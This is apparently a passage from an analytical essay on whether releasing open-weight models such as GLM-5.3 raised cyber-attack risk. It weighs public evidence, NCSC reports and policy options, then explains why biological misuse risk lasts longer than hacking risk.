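Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied on 6 October with a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, which he quotes in a later post, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert 2026). He wrote in the October post that GLM-5.3 was as capable as the model people had feared in April, and that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He thought that if Mythos itself had leaked, there would have been more incidents, but it would have looked like existing trends speeding up, not a sudden break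 from them. He was arguing partly against warnings like that of the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

Anthropic and Lambert were mostly answering different questions, but they disagree about how much an absence of known attacks should reassure us. A released model can make attackers more capable even if they haven't yet used it in an attack.

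Let *p* be the probability that investigators publicly link any one serious attack to GLM-5.3 within the first few weeks. If there were *n* such attacks, the chance of hearing about none of them is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attack had a 5% chance of leaving a public trace (an invented figure), ten attacks would leave none about 60% of the time, and a hundred would leave none less than 1% of the time. The absence of public traces up to early October is therefore decent evidence against a very large number of serious attacks, but very weak evidence against ten.

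There are good reasons to think *p* is low. Investigators can usually see which commands an intruder ran, but seldom which model wrote them. Victims may take months to notice an intrusion and often keep quiet about it. When someone misuses a hosted model, the provider has a record, but nobody has an equivalent record for a model on a criminal's own server. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites two reports in which Anthropic documented attackers using agents to work through the stages of an intrusion, which Anthropic could do because the attackers were using Claude. The lack of such records for self-hosted models may explain another of Lambert's observations, reported in the Donweb article, that public information mostly connects known attacks with closed models, not open ones.

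For a catastrophe, though, *p* matters much less. If power grids or banks had been failing across a country, everyone would have known, whichever model was responsible. Lambert's evidence is therefore strong against predictions of immediate disaster, but weak against a claim like Anthropic's that attackers have become more capable.

Later reports were more worrying. In late October a run of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, led people to speak of "Black October", and the Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his earlier view but was "nervous about it", and that "fine" was perhaps not the right word for what was coming. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox attack, for example, the attacker still has to get victims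 to visit the page.

The British evidence also changed. On 22 September Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. It blamed ready-made attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

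The timing is only weak evidence that GLM-5.3, whose weights had come out just before September, caused the rise. GLM-5.2 had been available since June, the attack software was spreading at the same time, and resold access to closed models may account for part of the rise. Martin's article doesn't name a specific model. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

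So far, the evidence fits Lambert's acceleration better than a disaster. It also supports Anthropic's point that cheap, capable models help attackers, though nobody can say how much of the increase is due to GLM-5.3. The NCSC's finding supports hardening targets, because it means that existing defences would work, but organisations have known about these defences for years and many still haven't adopted them.

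Lawfare, a site on law and national security, has published an argument that governments should focus less on mandatory guardrails and export bans and more on securing government and private systems, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". That is right about weights that are already public, but withholding the weights of unreleased models gives people months to secure those systems, so governments have reason to do both.

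### Why biology is different

AISI cautions that its results apply only to hacking, and the idea of a head start applies poorly to biology. A software company can write a fix in a day and send it to millions of computers within a week. People can't be protected from a new virus that quickly. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines in December. That was a record, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. A head start of four to seven months would have run out before the first authorisation, even if someone had known in advance which virus to prepare for.

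Other defences, such as good masks and cleaner indoor air, don't depend on knowing the virus. They work against almost anything that spreads through the air, but governments have to pay for factories, stockpiles and building work years before they need them. Companies that make DNA to order can also check each order against a list of sequences from known dangerous organisms, which they can update quickly. But this screening has much the same weakness as monitored hosting, because a customer refused by a careful company can look for a careless one. Where screening is voluntary, strict companies also bear costs that their rivals avoid.

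Using the same model for defence also helps less against a deliberate outbreak than against hacking. The model may speed up the design of a vaccine, but volunteers still have to receive it in trials, their immune systems take weeks to respond, and factories then have to make it. Someone trying to cause an outbreak would also need to do laboratory work, which is a real obstacle that hackers don't face. It also gives defenders a chance to intervene, for instance when someone orders materials. But that obstacle existed before the model's release, and good advice from the model could lower it.

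The biggest difference between biology and hacking is how long dangerous knowledge lasts. Once everyone has installed a fix for a software flaw, knowing about the flaw is worthless. Knowledge of how a virus spreads stays true for as long as the virus and human bodies stay roughly the same. A vaccine can make some of that knowledge much less dangerous, but only for the diseases it covers and the people who get it. A model released in 2026 with serious biological knowledge could therefore still be dangerous in 2036, when its hacking skills would probably be useful only against machines that haven't been updated. This gives developers more reason to filter out dangerous biological knowledge before release, and filtering is also easier in biology than in hacking.
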